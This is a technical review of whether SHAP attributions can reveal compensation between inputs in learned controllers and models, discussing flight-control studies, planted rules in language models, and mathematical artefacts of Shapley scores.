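SHAP identified the input that matters most for turning, and the map showed where the turning leads. SHAP could hardly have shown where it leads, because it explained one agent's action at one moment, and a group results from many actions by many agents. In *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025), Beechey, Smith and Şimşek explain an agent's behaviour, outcomes and predictions separately, each with its own Shapley calculation. They had argued in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023) that previous uses of Shapley values in reinforcement learning were "incorrect or incomplete", partly because those uses overlooked performance.

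Mi and colleagues conclude that the agents implicitly learn the geometry of their surroundings and use it as a target, but a simpler rule would explain the same map. A prey that always turns away from the nearest predator will move until a second predator is just as close, which puts it on a boundary. The order of the inputs can explain the abrupt change in turning. The network receives the predators in order of distance, so crossing a boundary swaps the first two entries and changes almost nothing else. The turning rate would not jump if the network treated the two entries alike, so the jump is good evidence for what SHAP suggested about the nearest predator, and better evidence than the retraining. But it doesn't show that the network represents the boundary.

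Mi and colleagues also put the prey in a walled area, where they swim in circles. To test whether the predators or the walls cause the circling, they overwrote the nearest predator's relative position with (0, 0), which removes any information about its direction. The prey still circled and avoided the walls, so the walls seem to be enough. However, a predator at exactly the prey's own position is an off-manifold input, since the two would have collided first. Mi and colleagues also observed circling with no predators present, which is better evidence that the walls are enough.

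### Flight controllers with simple rules

Researchers at Delft University of Technology used SHAP to recover the rule that a controller had learned, then tested whether the rule could replace the controller. The controller flies a simulated Cessna Citation, a small business jet, using a neural network that converts the aircraft's angles and rates of rotation into movements of the elevator (pitch), ailerons (roll) and rudder (yaw). The network keeps learning during the flight, and the researchers did not specify what form its rule should take.

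van Zijl (2022), in *Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence to Increase Transparency of Reinforcement Learning*, plotted each input's SHAP values against the input itself. SHAP needs a fixed model, so van Zijl first wrote an algorithm to pick out stretches of flight in which the network's weights hardly changed. Within these stretches the plots were straight lines. In a linear model, the slope of such a line is the input's weight. The network, which could have learned something much more complicated, was apparently using weighted sums.

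To check this, van Zijl averaged the slopes over the flight, built fixed linear controllers from them and used these to fly the aircraft on the same mission. The flight was stable. The aileron commands and the roll rate were very close to those of the learning controller, but the pitch rate followed its target noticeably less well. Van Zijl suspected that the elevator control has to adapt to changes in airspeed, and left this for further research.

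de Haro Pizarroso and van Kampen (2023), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for the Analysis of Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the analysis in harder conditions, where the aircraft's own response is not linear. Two of their manoeuvres involved pitching up and down just above the speed at which the aircraft stalls, and the third involved rolling while flying 13 degrees sideways to the airflow. The SHAP plots again showed nearly straight lines in all three. They rebuilt a linear controller from the slopes, fed it the recorded states of the aircraft and compared its commands with the real ones. For the rolling manoeuvre the two agreed closely. For the pitching manoeuvres they didn't, and in one of them the linear controller missed an entire component of the elevator's movement.

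The lines were as straight in the two manoeuvres where the linear rule failed as in the one where it worked. The rule failed because the weights were assumed to be constant. De Haro Pizarroso and van Kampen had chosen segments in which no weight varied by more than 10% of the largest, and had calculated the SHAP values with the weights from the middle of each segment. When they divided one pitching segment into ten shorter ones, they found a different slope in each, and the rebuilt commands matched much better. Some improvement was likely anyway, because ten short lines fit almost any smooth curve better than one long line. Still, the changing slopes suggest that the controller uses a simple rule at each moment and keeps adjusting it, much as conventional autopilots switch between linear rules for different flight conditions. During recovery from a stall, when there was little time to adjust,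 the rule became slightly curved.

Other patterns in learned controllers remain unexplained. In a preliminary study, van Zijl trained an agent to land a simulated spacecraft on the moon. According to the SHAP values, altitude pushed the agent towards counter-clockwise rotation above a height of 0.3 and towards clockwise rotation below it. Van Zijl did not know why the agent had learned this or whether it was useful. An experiment that varied only the altitude input could at least have confirmed the switch.

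Attribution scores also depend on the stage of training. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025) applies SHAP to a controller for industrial air compressors. In well-trained versions, the air pressure and the first demand forecast were the most important inputs. After only five rounds of training, the level of one compressor ranked first. The paper calls this ranking incorrect, but it may accurately show which inputs the poorly trained controller relied on.

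### Has SHAP revealed learned compensation?

Published cases of someone interpreting a SHAP pattern itself as compensation are hard to find. The clearest is also in van Zijl's thesis. In a second simulated flight, the ailerons lost three quarters of their effect after 67 seconds. About 50 seconds later, the controller was following the desired roll rate closely again. The SHAP lines for the most important inputs to the aileron command, such as the roll rate and its error, were steeper after the failure. Van Zijl took the steeper lines to illustrate how the controller tolerates the fault.

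This reading is plausible. If the ailerons have a quarter of their normal effect, the controller must command about four times the movement to get the same response, so compensation requires steeper slopes. Van Zijl also compared slopes rather than the sizes of the scores, which avoids the problem described earlier, where a score grows only because its input has grown. In the flight without a failure, many of the slopes stayed about the same throughout.

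But van Zijl flew the aircraft only with the rules extracted from the normal flight, not with those extracted after the failure, and did not test what would have happened if the controller had stopped learning at the moment of failure. The recovery of the roll rate shows that the system as a whole coped, but the explanation of how it coped rests on the plots. The compensation was also expected, because van Zijl had chosen this type of controller partly for its known ability to adapt to faults, so SHAP revealed at most the form that this designed ability took.

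More surprisingly, the rudder's slopes also became steeper, although in theory the controller had no need to change its use of the rudder. The aircraft slipped sideways more, by up to about 0.5 degrees instead of 0.1. Van Zijl considers this an unwanted side effect. The rudder and aileron commands come from the same network and share neurons, so learning to move the ailerons further may have changed the rudder commands too. This is a reasonable guess, but van Zijl did not test it by training separate networks, which the paper proposes.

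The rudder also affects roll, which allows another possible reading. In SHAP plots from flights without a failure, de Haro Pizarroso and van Kampen saw signs that the controller might be using the rudder to help control roll. The steeper rudder slopes after an aileron failure could therefore show the rudder compensating for the ailerons. The plots fit either account, but restoring the old rudder rule after the failure, while keeping the new aileron rule, would help to decide between them. If the rudder was compensating, the roll rate should then follow its target less closely.

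Attributions for robots that combine several senses look even more like one input taking over from another. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026) divides the output of robot-control models among two cameras, a language instruction and the robot's sense of its own joints. On 25 of 30 simulated tasks, the dominant source changed at least once between phases. In some tasks, the wrist camera contributed most at the start and joint sensing became more important later. However, nothing had failed in these experiments, and the paper doesn't claim compensation. Reaching for an object and putting it down need different information, so we should expect the dominant source to change even when every sensor works.

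Attributions can also credit a data source that is missing. In *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, Kamalov (2026) studied models that predict whether a patient's mild cognitive impairment will progress to Alzheimer's disease within three years. Kamalov took the complete records of 307 patients and removed every combination of four expensive types of data, such as brain scans and spinal-fluid tests. Between 12% and 23% of the total attribution went to the missing data, depending on how the model filled the gaps. When all four types were missing, the share was 28% to 45%.

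These scores may be correctly calculated, since the model receives a number in place of the missing test and may respond to it. But if someone looked for compensation in the remaining sources' shares of the total, that total would include the credit given to the missing test. Kamalov also had the real values and could restore them to see what changed, which made it possible to check reports that language models had written from the attributions. The reports were right about whether a missing test would change the prediction in only 27% to 41% of cases before Kamalov added a step that checked such statements against the model.

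Studies that remove sensors directly, without SHAP, don't always support a claim of compensation either. *Reliability-aware multimodal sensor fusion for human motion monitoring with safety-constrained neurorobotic feedback* tests a network that recognises athletes' movements from several sensors, using synthetic data. The network still did better than guessing whichever sensor was removed, and the paper concludes that it has learned "genuine cross-modal alternatives". Plain redundancy would give the same result. The system also recalculates each sensor's reliability after a removal, so some of the adjustment is designed.

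A better test is whether a second sensor helps more as the first gets worse. *FogDrive* (2026) describes this kind of experiment with simulated driving data, in which fog degrades the camera and the laser scanner but not the radar. Adding radar improved object detection at every fog density, but it helped most in moderate fog and least in dense fog. This looks like general help rather than compensation, although the radar covered only a forward wedge containing 43% of the objects and lacked some of the information that real radar provides.

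A controller can cope with a fault without changing its rule. Montana, Jacobs and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning Control for Natural Circulation in a Marine Pressurised Water Reactor*, trained an agent to run as many heaters as possible in a simulated submarine cooling system without exceeding a temperature limit. When they introduced a fault that weakened the cooling, the agent switched off more heaters. The agent observes the temperature, so a rule of using fewer heaters when the water is hotter would produce this response, whether or not the agent can recognise a fault.

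Behaviour that looks learned can also come from the aircraft itself. In one of de Haro Pizarroso and van Kampen's manoeuvres, the jet repeatedly stalled and recovered. When they replaced the learned controller with a simple conventional one, the recovery was very similar, so they concluded that the aircraft's natural stability was probably responsible.

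## Do attributions find a mechanism that is known to be there?

Most of the cases above had no known right answer to compare the attributions with. Other researchers have therefore planted a rule in a model, or made a known edit to its input, and measured how well attributions recover it. The results range from nearly perfect to no better than chance.

### Code words in medical notes

The best results come from a test of decision models, a type of language model that returns a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, Delaunay (2026) gave such models short notes about minor complaints and added a rule to the question. For example, if the note contains the code word "saffron", the model must class the case as an immediate emergency whatever the symptoms. Other rules applied when the note contained either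 of two code words, any of three, or both of two. Some notes also contained a decoy, such as "satin" next to the real code word "velvet".

A planted rule is a mechanism only if the model follows it. The smallest of the seven models almost never did, while those with at least 3 billion parameters did so in about 85% to 96% of cases. Delaunay therefore used six of the models and computed attributions only for cases where the model had followed the rule. If a rule has k code words, the score is the share of the k top-ranked words that are code words. The table compares SHAP with removing one word at a time, LIME (which fits a simple linear model to the outputs for many altered versions of the note) and a random ranking.

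| Rule | One word removed at a time | LIME | SHAP | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One code word | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.09 |
| Either of two | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.98 | 0.07 |
| Any of three | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.33 |
| Both of two | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.24 |
| One code word and a decoy | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.01 |

SHAP's advantage is largest when one code word can stand in for another. If either word is enough, removing only one hardly changes the probability. SHAP also runs the model on notes that lack both words, so both get credit. Similarly, removing a backup sensor may change nothing while the main sensor works.

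However, the scores do not show which rule the model follows. Suppose the output is 1 when the rule applies and 0 otherwise, and the note contains both code words. If either word is enough, the first word added raises the output by 1 and the second adds nothing. If the rule needs both, the first adds nothing and the second adds 1. Averaged over the two orders, each word scores ½ under both rules. The interaction does differ, because its building block is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for "either" and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1 for "both".

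Delaunay narrowed each note down to its five top-ranked words, then used this sign to identify the rule. This recovered the right words and the right sign in 88% of cases for "either of two", 83% for "any of three" and 100% for "both of two". With log-odds instead, which spread out probabilities close to 0 and 1, the figures were 98%, 96% and 91%. When the true pair of code words was known, four runs of the model (with neither word, each alone and both) gave the right sign in at least 98% of cases. Oh's two cases, described earlier, were harder because one input of the AND function was off, which makes the signs the same.

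Delaunay also asked four language models to predict a decision model's answers from an explanation, without seeing the rule. In ten of the test notes, the rule needed two code words and only one was present. The largest language model predicted none of these ten correctly from SHAP scores alone, but all ten when it also had the signs of the interactions. A second model improved to nine out of ten, but the other two still got only one right.

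These conditions favoured SHAP because the code words were the only reason to class a minor complaint as an emergency. Delaunay also wrote emergency notes that mixed real warning signs with irrelevant and merely alarming details. For one small model, about 48% of the top-ranked words were in the sentences with warning signs, compared with 33% for a random ranking. The 48% is lower than the code-word result and harder to interpret, because the warning signs should decide the case but the model may have reached the right answer from other words.

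### Planted writing habits

Sovrano (2025), in *Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Behaviours in LLMs?*, planted rules that change how a language model writes. Three GPT models and two Llama models each explained thousands of topics in climate, health and gender equality. Before explaining a topic, the model rated it from 1 to 5 on eleven properties, such as how common, positive or controversial it is. Software then added an instruction to the request whenever the ratings met a condition.

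The simplest rule required a single sentence unless the topic had the highest commonality rating. The second used both commonality and positivity. Uncommon topics with a middling or high positivity rating got a long explanation, and the more positive of these also got a negative slant. The third added convoluted language if the interdisciplinarity rating was 1, 3 or 5, but not if it was 2 or 4.

Sovrano used SHAP to attribute measures such as the length and readability of the explanation to the eleven ratings. When SHAP needed a new combination of ratings, Sovrano used the recorded answer for the most similar topic. The scores therefore describe a fixed collection of answers, and SHAP never ran the language model on anything new.

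Averaged over all topics, SHAP ranked a relevant property first 42% of the time on each GPT model and 33% of the time on each Llama model. Sovrano gives no chance level, but a random ranking of eleven properties would put a relevant one first 9% of the time if one property matters and 18% if two do. SHAP did better than that, but its top property was still irrelevant more often than not. Even for the simplest rule, SHAP ranked commonality first in only two models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. It ranked commonality second in GPT-3.5 Turbo, fourth in the larger Llama model and about seventh in the smaller one.

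Some of these failures may be due to weak planting. On a scale from 0 to 1, the correlation between commonality and length was 0.87 for GPT-4o mini but only 0.15 for the smaller Llama, so there was less of a pattern to find. This can't be the whole explanation, because SHAP ranked commonality first in GPT-4o, where the correlation was 0.32, but fourth in the larger Llama, where it was 0.46.

Even a correct ranking can show that commonality matters without showing which topics get short answers. Sovrano therefore compared two methods that produce explicit rules. RuleFit builds many decision trees, turns their branches into if-then rules and keeps those that best predict the output. Sovrano's own method, RuleSHAP, adds SHAP scores to this process so that the trees use high-scoring properties more often and rules containing those properties are more likely to be kept. The table gives average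 scores over the five models.

| | One property | Two properties combined | Disconnected values |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP: a relevant property comes first | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| RuleFit: the exact rule comes first | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| RuleSHAP: the exact rule comes first | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.40 |

Across all the rules, RuleSHAP scored 0.571 and RuleFit 0.314. RuleSHAP's advantage is mostly in recovering the exact form of the rule. When Sovrano measured whether the top rule picked out the same topics as the planted one, the two methods were almost equal, at 0.76 and 0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Both methods also return far too many rules to read (RuleSHAP produced between 943 and 2,316 per model), but the planted rule sometimes stands out. In one GPT-4o example, the rule that uncommon, positive topics get longer explanations had 18 times the importance of the next rule on the list.

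### Deleting and inserting a word

A failing sensor removes information, so anyone looking for compensation needs to know whether attributions detect missing information as well as information that is present. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested this on GPT-2 Small, an early language model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large set (here 32,768). Many of these features correspond to a recognisable idea. Xie and Al-Moubayed trained a small classifier to judge from the features whether a sentence about a film was positive or negative, then used SHAP to divide the classifier's output among the features.

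They then made 100 pairs of sentences that differed by a known edit. Some edits deleted the only word that expressed a sentiment, and others added a clause of the form "it was …" to a neutral sentence. SHAP should give high scores to the features whose activity changed between the two sentences. The measure is the probability that a changed feature outranks a randomly chosen unchanged one, so guessing gives 0.5. SHAP reached 0.79 for insertions but only 0.52 for deletions. The deletions did affect GPT-2. In 77% of them, its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word moved in the expected direction.

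Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that attributions detect the presence of an influence more reliably than its absence, perhaps because a deletion spreads small changes over many features. Another possible reason is that, for a linear classifier, a feature's SHAP score depends on how far the feature is from its average. A feature that is usually off therefore gets the same small score in every sentence where it is off, whether somebody deleted the relevant word or it was never there.

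But the two kinds of edit also differed in position. Xie and Al-Moubayed recorded the features at the end of each sentence, which is where they added the new clauses, whereas a deleted word could be anywhere. A single ranking averaged over 2,000 sentences also scored 0.79 on the insertions, although it contains no information about the particular sentence. SHAP may have given high scores to the features that such clauses usually activate, so the result for insertions is weaker evidence than it looks.

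The same experiments show that agreement between attribution methods is poor evidence that any of them is right. For a classifier with one hidden layer, the rankings from SHAP and two other methods had pairwise correlations of 0.42 to 0.80. When Xie and Al-Moubayed increased each feature inside GPT-2 and measured the effect, SHAP's ranking had a correlation of only 0.28 with the size of the effects and no reliable correlation with their direction. They applied SHAP to the classifier and not to GPT-2 itself, which may account for part of this gap.

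### Why the scores cannot settle how a model responds

Better computation would not remove the problem. According to the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, one cannot tell from the scores alone whether a model's output rises or falls with an input. The theorem requires a method to be complete (the scores add up to the output minus the background average) and linear (the method treats a purely additive model input by input), and interventional SHAP is both.

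There are also two assumptions about the setting. The input must be able to vary continuously around the case, and some of the background data must lie outside the range of change. The class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with straight-line segments outside it. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size meet this second condition.

The proof constructs two models with the same scores and opposite behaviour. Suppose the input in question is 0 in the case to be explained, and the background data contain equal numbers of cases at −1 and 1.

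1. Between −0.1 and 0.1, let the first model return the input and the second return minus the input. One rises and the other falls, and both return 0 for the case itself.
2. Let both models ignore all their other inputs. By linearity and completeness, those inputs score zero, and the input in question gets the whole difference between the output and the background average.
3. Outside the range, bend both functions so that they reach −5 at −1 and at 1. The background average is then −5, and the score is 0 − (−5) = 5 in both models.

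Anyone who sees only the scores must give the same answer for both models, so one answer will be wrong. Replacing −5 with 0 would give both models a score of zero, although neither is insensitive to the input. The same construction works for any pair of behaviours and any score. Bilodeau and colleagues express the result as a limit on every possible way of reading the scores:

$$\text{specificity}+\text{sensitivity}\le 1$$

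Here the specificity is the probability of a correct answer for the worst-case model of the first kind, such as a rising one, and the sensitivity is the corresponding probability for the second kind. Tossing a coin gives ½ + ½ = 1, and always answering "rising" gives 1 + 0 = 1. This result holds even if the inputs are independent, unlike a separate impossibility result about correlated inputs.

Training may rarely produce such awkward models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also examined simple curves and trained networks. For curves of the form $ax^n-x$, with $a$ drawn at random from a normal distribution, the sign of the score at $x=1$ differs from that of the slope between 25% and 50% of the time, under mild conditions on the background. For the trained networks, they used five tabular and three image datasets, trained ten networks on each, and computed attributions for 20 test cases per network.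 They used the attributions to judge whether raising an input raised the output and to identify inputs to which the output was unusually sensitive. To obtain the right answers, they varied one input at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the output.

SHAP was close to random guessing in almost all of these tests. On some tabular datasets, simpler methods that examine only the neighbourhood of the case, such as the slope of the output, did much better. On images, every method was close to guessing, though that test was demanding because each input was a single pixel. The tabular results show that the problem the theorem describes also occurs in practice.

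The theorem doesn't cover linear models, where the scores reveal the weights. It also doesn't apply if the range of change in question includes all the background data, because there is then no room to alter the function outside that range. This helps explain why SHAP did so well with Delaunay's code words. A word is either present or absent, and the reference is a note without it, so SHAP runs the model on exactly the change in question. In Bilodeau and colleagues' tests, the changes in question were small, but SHAP compared the case with background data that could be far from it.

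The most important limit is that the theorem does not restrict the direct queries that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend instead. They calculate how many runs of the model a direct test of one input takes if the output cannot change faster than a known rate $L$. The test picks $n$ random values of the input within a distance $\delta$ and reports an effect if any of them changes the output by more than $\varepsilon$. It never reports an effect for an input that has none, and it detects a real one with probability

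$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

With $L=1$, $\delta=0.05$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the term in brackets is 0.6, so five runs detect an effect with probability 1 − 0.6⁵ = 0.92. But the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that have to vary together. For ten inputs, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that a 90% chance of detection takes roughly 20,000 runs. At the same rate of growth, twenty inputs would take about 200 million.

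### Searching without knowing the answer

Direct queries work well for someone who already has a question, such as whether a controller relies more on its motion sensor when the image blurs. Attributions might help someone who doesn't yet know what to ask. In 2022 Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained image classifiers to rely on planted signals and examined whether explanations would reveal this reliance to a user who did not know the signal. The methods they tested, which included feature attributions, were ineffective, especially for signals that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attributions also sometimes suggested that a model relied on a planted signal when it did not.

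The later experiments are easier than a real search because their designs rely on knowing the answer. Delaunay's score counts as many top words as the rule has code words, but someone who didn't know the rule wouldn't know how many to count. Sovrano's list of eleven properties includes every property the planted rules use. A rule based on an unlisted property, such as the number of words in a topic's name, could have shown up only through a correlated property on the list.

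Sovrano also applied RuleSHAP to the language models without any planted rule. The smaller Llama, for example, wrote more subjectively about topics it had rated as complex, uncommon and negative. The effects of the extracted rules on subjectivity had the same direction for 96% of topics held back from the analysis, so this looks like a stable pattern that nobody specified. Its cause is still unclear, because Sovrano did not vary the rated properties one at a time, and uncommon, negative topics differ from others in many ways. Sovrano recommends treating such rules as hypotheses for targeted tests.

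None of these experiments planted compensation, which is likely to be harder to find than most of the rules they used. A switch between sensors depends on at least two inputs, appears only when one of them fails, and involves the kind of loss that SHAP missed in GPT-2. SHAP could easily miss the switch too, so unremarkable scores are weak evidence that a controller does not compensate. False positives are also likely. In Sovrano's experiment, the top-ranked property was irrelevant more than half of the time, even though there was always a rule to find. An engineer who sees a high score for the motion sensor should therefore test it by varying that sensor directly. The engineer could also plant a known backup rule in a copy of the controller to see whether SHAP reveals it.

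## How can the arithmetic of SHAP imitate compensation?

SHAP values can make one input seem to take over from another even when the model always uses its inputs in the same way. The cause may be the method of summarising the scores, the choice of cases, the scale of the output, or the way SHAP fills in absent inputs. The model never changes in the calculations below, so any apparent change in how it uses its inputs is an artefact.

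### Shares of a total

In the averaging model described earlier, the working sensor's share of the total rose from 50% to 100% when the other sensor failed, because the total fell from 4 to 2 while the working sensor's score stayed at 2.

Cappellazzo, Petridis and Pantic (2026) report shares in this way in *Dr. SHAP-AV*, a study of six speech recognition models that combine sound with video of the speaker's lips. For each source, they added up the absolute values of its scores and divided by the total for both sources. In clean speech, sound's share was 63% to 73% in most of the models. When they added background chatter ten times as powerful as the speech, this fell to between 39% and 46%. They conclude that the models have learned to shift towards the video when the sound is poor.

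That may be true, but the sound's share would also fall if the models used the video exactly as before and got less from the sound. On a second dataset, the sound's share in a model called Llama-AVSR fell from 65.4% to 46.0%. If the video's scores had not changed, a 55% drop in the sound's scores would have produced this fall. Cappellazzo and colleagues report only the shares, so we can't tell which scores changed. One model, Auto-AVSR, kept a share of about 57% at every noise level, so noise does not automatically lower the sound's share. The other models evidently respond to noise differently, but they could differ in how they use the sound, the video or both.

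Another problem is that absolute values hide the signs of the scores and any cancellation between them, as *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) notes. In the suppressor example described earlier, the two sensors had scores of +3 and −2 for an output of 1. As shares of the total absolute score, these become 60% and 40%, as if both sensors had pushed the output up.

When some Shapley values are negative, a share can even exceed 100%. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) uses Shapley values to divide a model's accuracy among video, sound and text. On synthetic data, Gemini 2.0's values are 0.07, −0.24 and 0.25 respectively, which add up to 0.08, so the text's share would be about 300%. The paper sensibly reports the values themselves and omits the percentages whenever a value is negative.

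### Cases chosen for their output

If a model returns the sum of two dice, $f=a+b$, each die's SHAP score is its number minus the average of 3.5. Over many rolls, the two scores are unrelated. But if we look only at rolls that add up to 7, every increase in one score comes with an equal decrease in the other. This trade-off comes from selecting rolls by their total, since the dice themselves are independent.

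A looser selection has a weaker effect of the same kind. Suppose $a$ and $b$ are independent and normally distributed, each with a variance of 1. Their sum and their difference are then independent of each other, and each has a variance of 2. Choosing cases by their sum changes the variance of the sum, to $V$ say, but leaves the variance of the difference at 2. Among the chosen cases, the correlation between the two scores is

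$$\frac{V-2}{V+2}.$$

Across all cases, $V=2$ and the correlation is zero. For the half with the highest outputs, $V$ is about 0.73 and the correlation is −0.47. For the top tenth, $V$ is about 0.34 and the correlation is −0.71, the same as for the interventional scores of the real suppressor.

People often want explanations for a selected group, such as rejected loans or high-risk patients. In a plot of only those cases, a model that simply adds two inputs can look just like one that uses one input to cancel noise in the other. Interaction values can't distinguish the two models, because they are zero for both. Plotting all the cases can, because the correlation between the two inputs' SHAP values then disappears for the model that only adds and remains for the one that cancels noise.

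SHAP scores add up to the model's output minus the reference, so among cases with the same output and reference, a fall in one score must be matched by a rise in the total of the others, whatever the model does. If the motion sensor's score rises as the camera's falls while the steering command stays the same, that is therefore little evidence that the model has learned to compensate.

### Probabilities close to 0 or 1

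Many classifiers add evidence as log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and then convert the total to a probability $p$. Suppose two inputs, $a$ and $b$, each add 3 to the log-odds, and the total is 0 without them. The table shows the scores of $b$ on both scales, first with $a$ present and then with $a$ at its reference value.

| | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Neither input | 0 | 0.500 |
| One input | 3 | 0.953 |
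| Both inputs | 6 | 0.998 |
| **Score of $b$ when $a$ is present** | 3 | 0.249 |
| **Score of $b$ when $a$ is at its reference** | 3 | 0.453 |

With $a$ present, $b$'s probability score is the average of 0.453 (if $b$ joins first) and 0.045 (if it joins second). When $a$ drops out, $b$'s score rises to 0.453, almost double, although $b$ still adds exactly 3 to the log-odds. The interaction is also misleading. It is built from 0.998 − 0.953 − 0.953 + 0.5 = −0.41, and we would expect a negative sign from a rule that needs only one of two inputs.

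Losing $a$ lowers the probability only from 0.998 to 0.953, so a system that acts on probabilities above 0.9 would make the same decision. This robustness is real, and it comes from redundancy, because the two inputs together supplied more evidence than the decision needed. Input $b$ also has a larger effect on the probability when $a$ is missing, but the model computes the same thing from $b$ in both cases. The extra effect comes from the curve the designer chose to convert log-odds to probabilities.

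Training does determine how much surplus there is. If each input added only 0.3 to the log-odds, the score of $b$ would be 0.073 with $a$ and 0.074 without it. A third input can also remove the surplus. If it subtracts 3 from the log-odds, losing $a$ lowers the probability from 0.953 to 0.5. A model that relied on $a$ alone and switched to $b$ when $a$ failed would keep the same output here.

Real classifiers are often this saturated. Given a note about a man with sudden facial droop and slurred speech, one of Delaunay's decision models put the probability that he needed immediate care at 0.987. Removing any single word changed this probability by less than 0.01. Ranking the words by these changes put "glasses" and "insistence", which have nothing to do with a stroke, in the top five. SHAP computed on the log-odds put "droop", "slurred" and "sudden" first.

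However, log-odds are not always the better scale. On that scale, a rise in probability from 0.0001 to 0.01 counts as much as a rise from 0.5 to 0.99 (about 4.6 in both cases), although the first would rarely matter. Such tiny probabilities are common in SHAP because it runs the model on many inputs with most of the evidence removed. On ordinary text, Delaunay found no consistent benefit from switching to log-odds.

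The choice of scale can also change how features rank by importance, as *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) shows for one model. We also can't always convert a value from one scale to the other, because SHAP averages over background cases. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) gives an example in which the log-odds are 0 or 4 with equal probability. Their average is 2, but the average of the corresponding probabilities is 0.74, which is a log-odds of 1.05. An analyst who sees one input take over from another should check whether this also happens on the other scale. If the pattern vanishes on the log-odds scale, as in the table, the output curve is the likely cause.

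### Combinations that never occur

Suppose two sensors each read 0 or 1 and always agree in the training data. Any function that returns their common reading is perfectly accurate on that data. But interventional SHAP also runs the model on (1, 0) and (0, 1), where the training data don't constrain the output. The table gives the SHAP scores for four such functions at (1, 1), with (0, 0) as the reference.

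| Model | Output at (1, 0) | Output at (0, 1) | Score of $a$ | Score of $b$ | Building block of the interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $(a+b)/2$ | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| The larger of $a$ and $b$ | 1 | 1 | ½ | ½ | −1 |
| $2a-b$ | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |

The four models behave identically on every case that occurs. The differences between the rows come entirely from two inputs that never appeared in training, but an analyst could read the rows as reliance on one sensor, redundancy, a backup and suppression.

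Whether this is a fault depends on the question. The scores describe the functions correctly, and a broken sensor could well produce the combination (1, 0). If the true value was 1 and the broken sensor read 0, the model that returns the larger reading would still give the right answer, although no training example rewarded this. It would give the wrong answer if a sensor stuck at 1 while the true value was 0. SHAP's off-manifold inputs are informative about a failure only if the filled-in values resemble what the failed sensor would produce, and background values drawn from healthy flights may not.

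In practice such combinations are hard to avoid. *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (Mohseni, Raff and Gaur, 2026) examines programs that judge from a file's contents whether it is malicious. Their inputs include counts of each byte value, measures of randomness, and details of the file's headers. These inputs depend on each other because they all come from the same file. The paper proves that whenever groups of inputs are dependent, the mixtures that interventional SHAP creates follow a different distribution from real files.

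The proof does not show that the resulting scores are badly wrong. A mixture can still happen to look like a real file, as *RelShap* (2026) acknowledges, and the model may give a sensible output for one that doesn't. Mohseni and colleagues measured the dependence between the groups but not its effect on interventional scores. For one of their three datasets they rely on synergy, where two groups of inputs predict the label better together than expected from their separate contributions. This is weak evidence for impossible combinations, because the two coin flips described earlier have maximal synergy even though all four combinations occur.

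Some versions of SHAP create more of these mixtures than others. In the fraud-review trial by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, one version sampled each absent input separately, which breaks even the relations among the absent inputs. The reviewers rated its explanations the clearest, so an explanation's clarity doesn't show whether it rests on realistic inputs.

### Credit for inputs the model ignores

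Conditional SHAP avoids impossible combinations of readings, but it can make a sensor that the model ignores look like a backup. Suppose a controller returns the reading of sensor $a$ and ignores sensor $b$. The readings are normally distributed with mean zero, equal variance and a correlation of 0.9, so when $b$ is 4, the expected value of $a$ is 3.6.

| | Both sensors read 4 | $a$ reads 0, $b$ reads 4 |
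|---|---|---|
| Value with $a$ only | 4 | 0 |
| Value with $b$ only | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Output | 4 | 0 |
| **Score of $a$** | 2.2 | −1.8 |
| **Score of $b$** | 1.8 | 1.8 |

After the failure, $b$ seems to push the output up while the broken sensor pushes it down, even though the controller has no connection to $b$. A reader might wrongly conclude that the controller is using $b$ to compensate, but that the effect is slightly too weak. Interventional SHAP would give $b$ a score of exactly zero in both cases.

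Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, already warned that some versions of the method give credit to features the model does not even refer to. Mohseni and colleagues derive a formula for the two-input case. If the model's output is $g(B)$ and it ignores $R$, the conditional score of $R$ is

$$\phi_R=\tfrac12\bigl(\mathbb{E}[g(B)\mid R=r]-\mathbb{E}[g(B)]\bigr),$$

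which is half of what $R$ tells us about the output. This depends on the data as well as the model, so the score can change sign when the data change. Suppose $g(B)=B$ and half of all files have $B=1$. If 80% of the files with $R=1$ also have $B=1$, then $R$ scores ½(0.8 − 0.5) = +0.15. In another collection of files the figure might be 20%, and the same model would give the same file a score of −0.15 for $R$.

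A change in the size of a score is just as troublesome for anyone studying sensor failures. In the controller above, the score of $b$ is half the correlation times its reading. Suppose an engineer computes conditional SHAP separately for two sets of flights, and the correlation is 0.3 in one and 0.9 in the other. A reading of 4 then scores 0.6 in the first set and 1.8 in the second, so the importance of $b$ appears to triple even though the controller never uses it.

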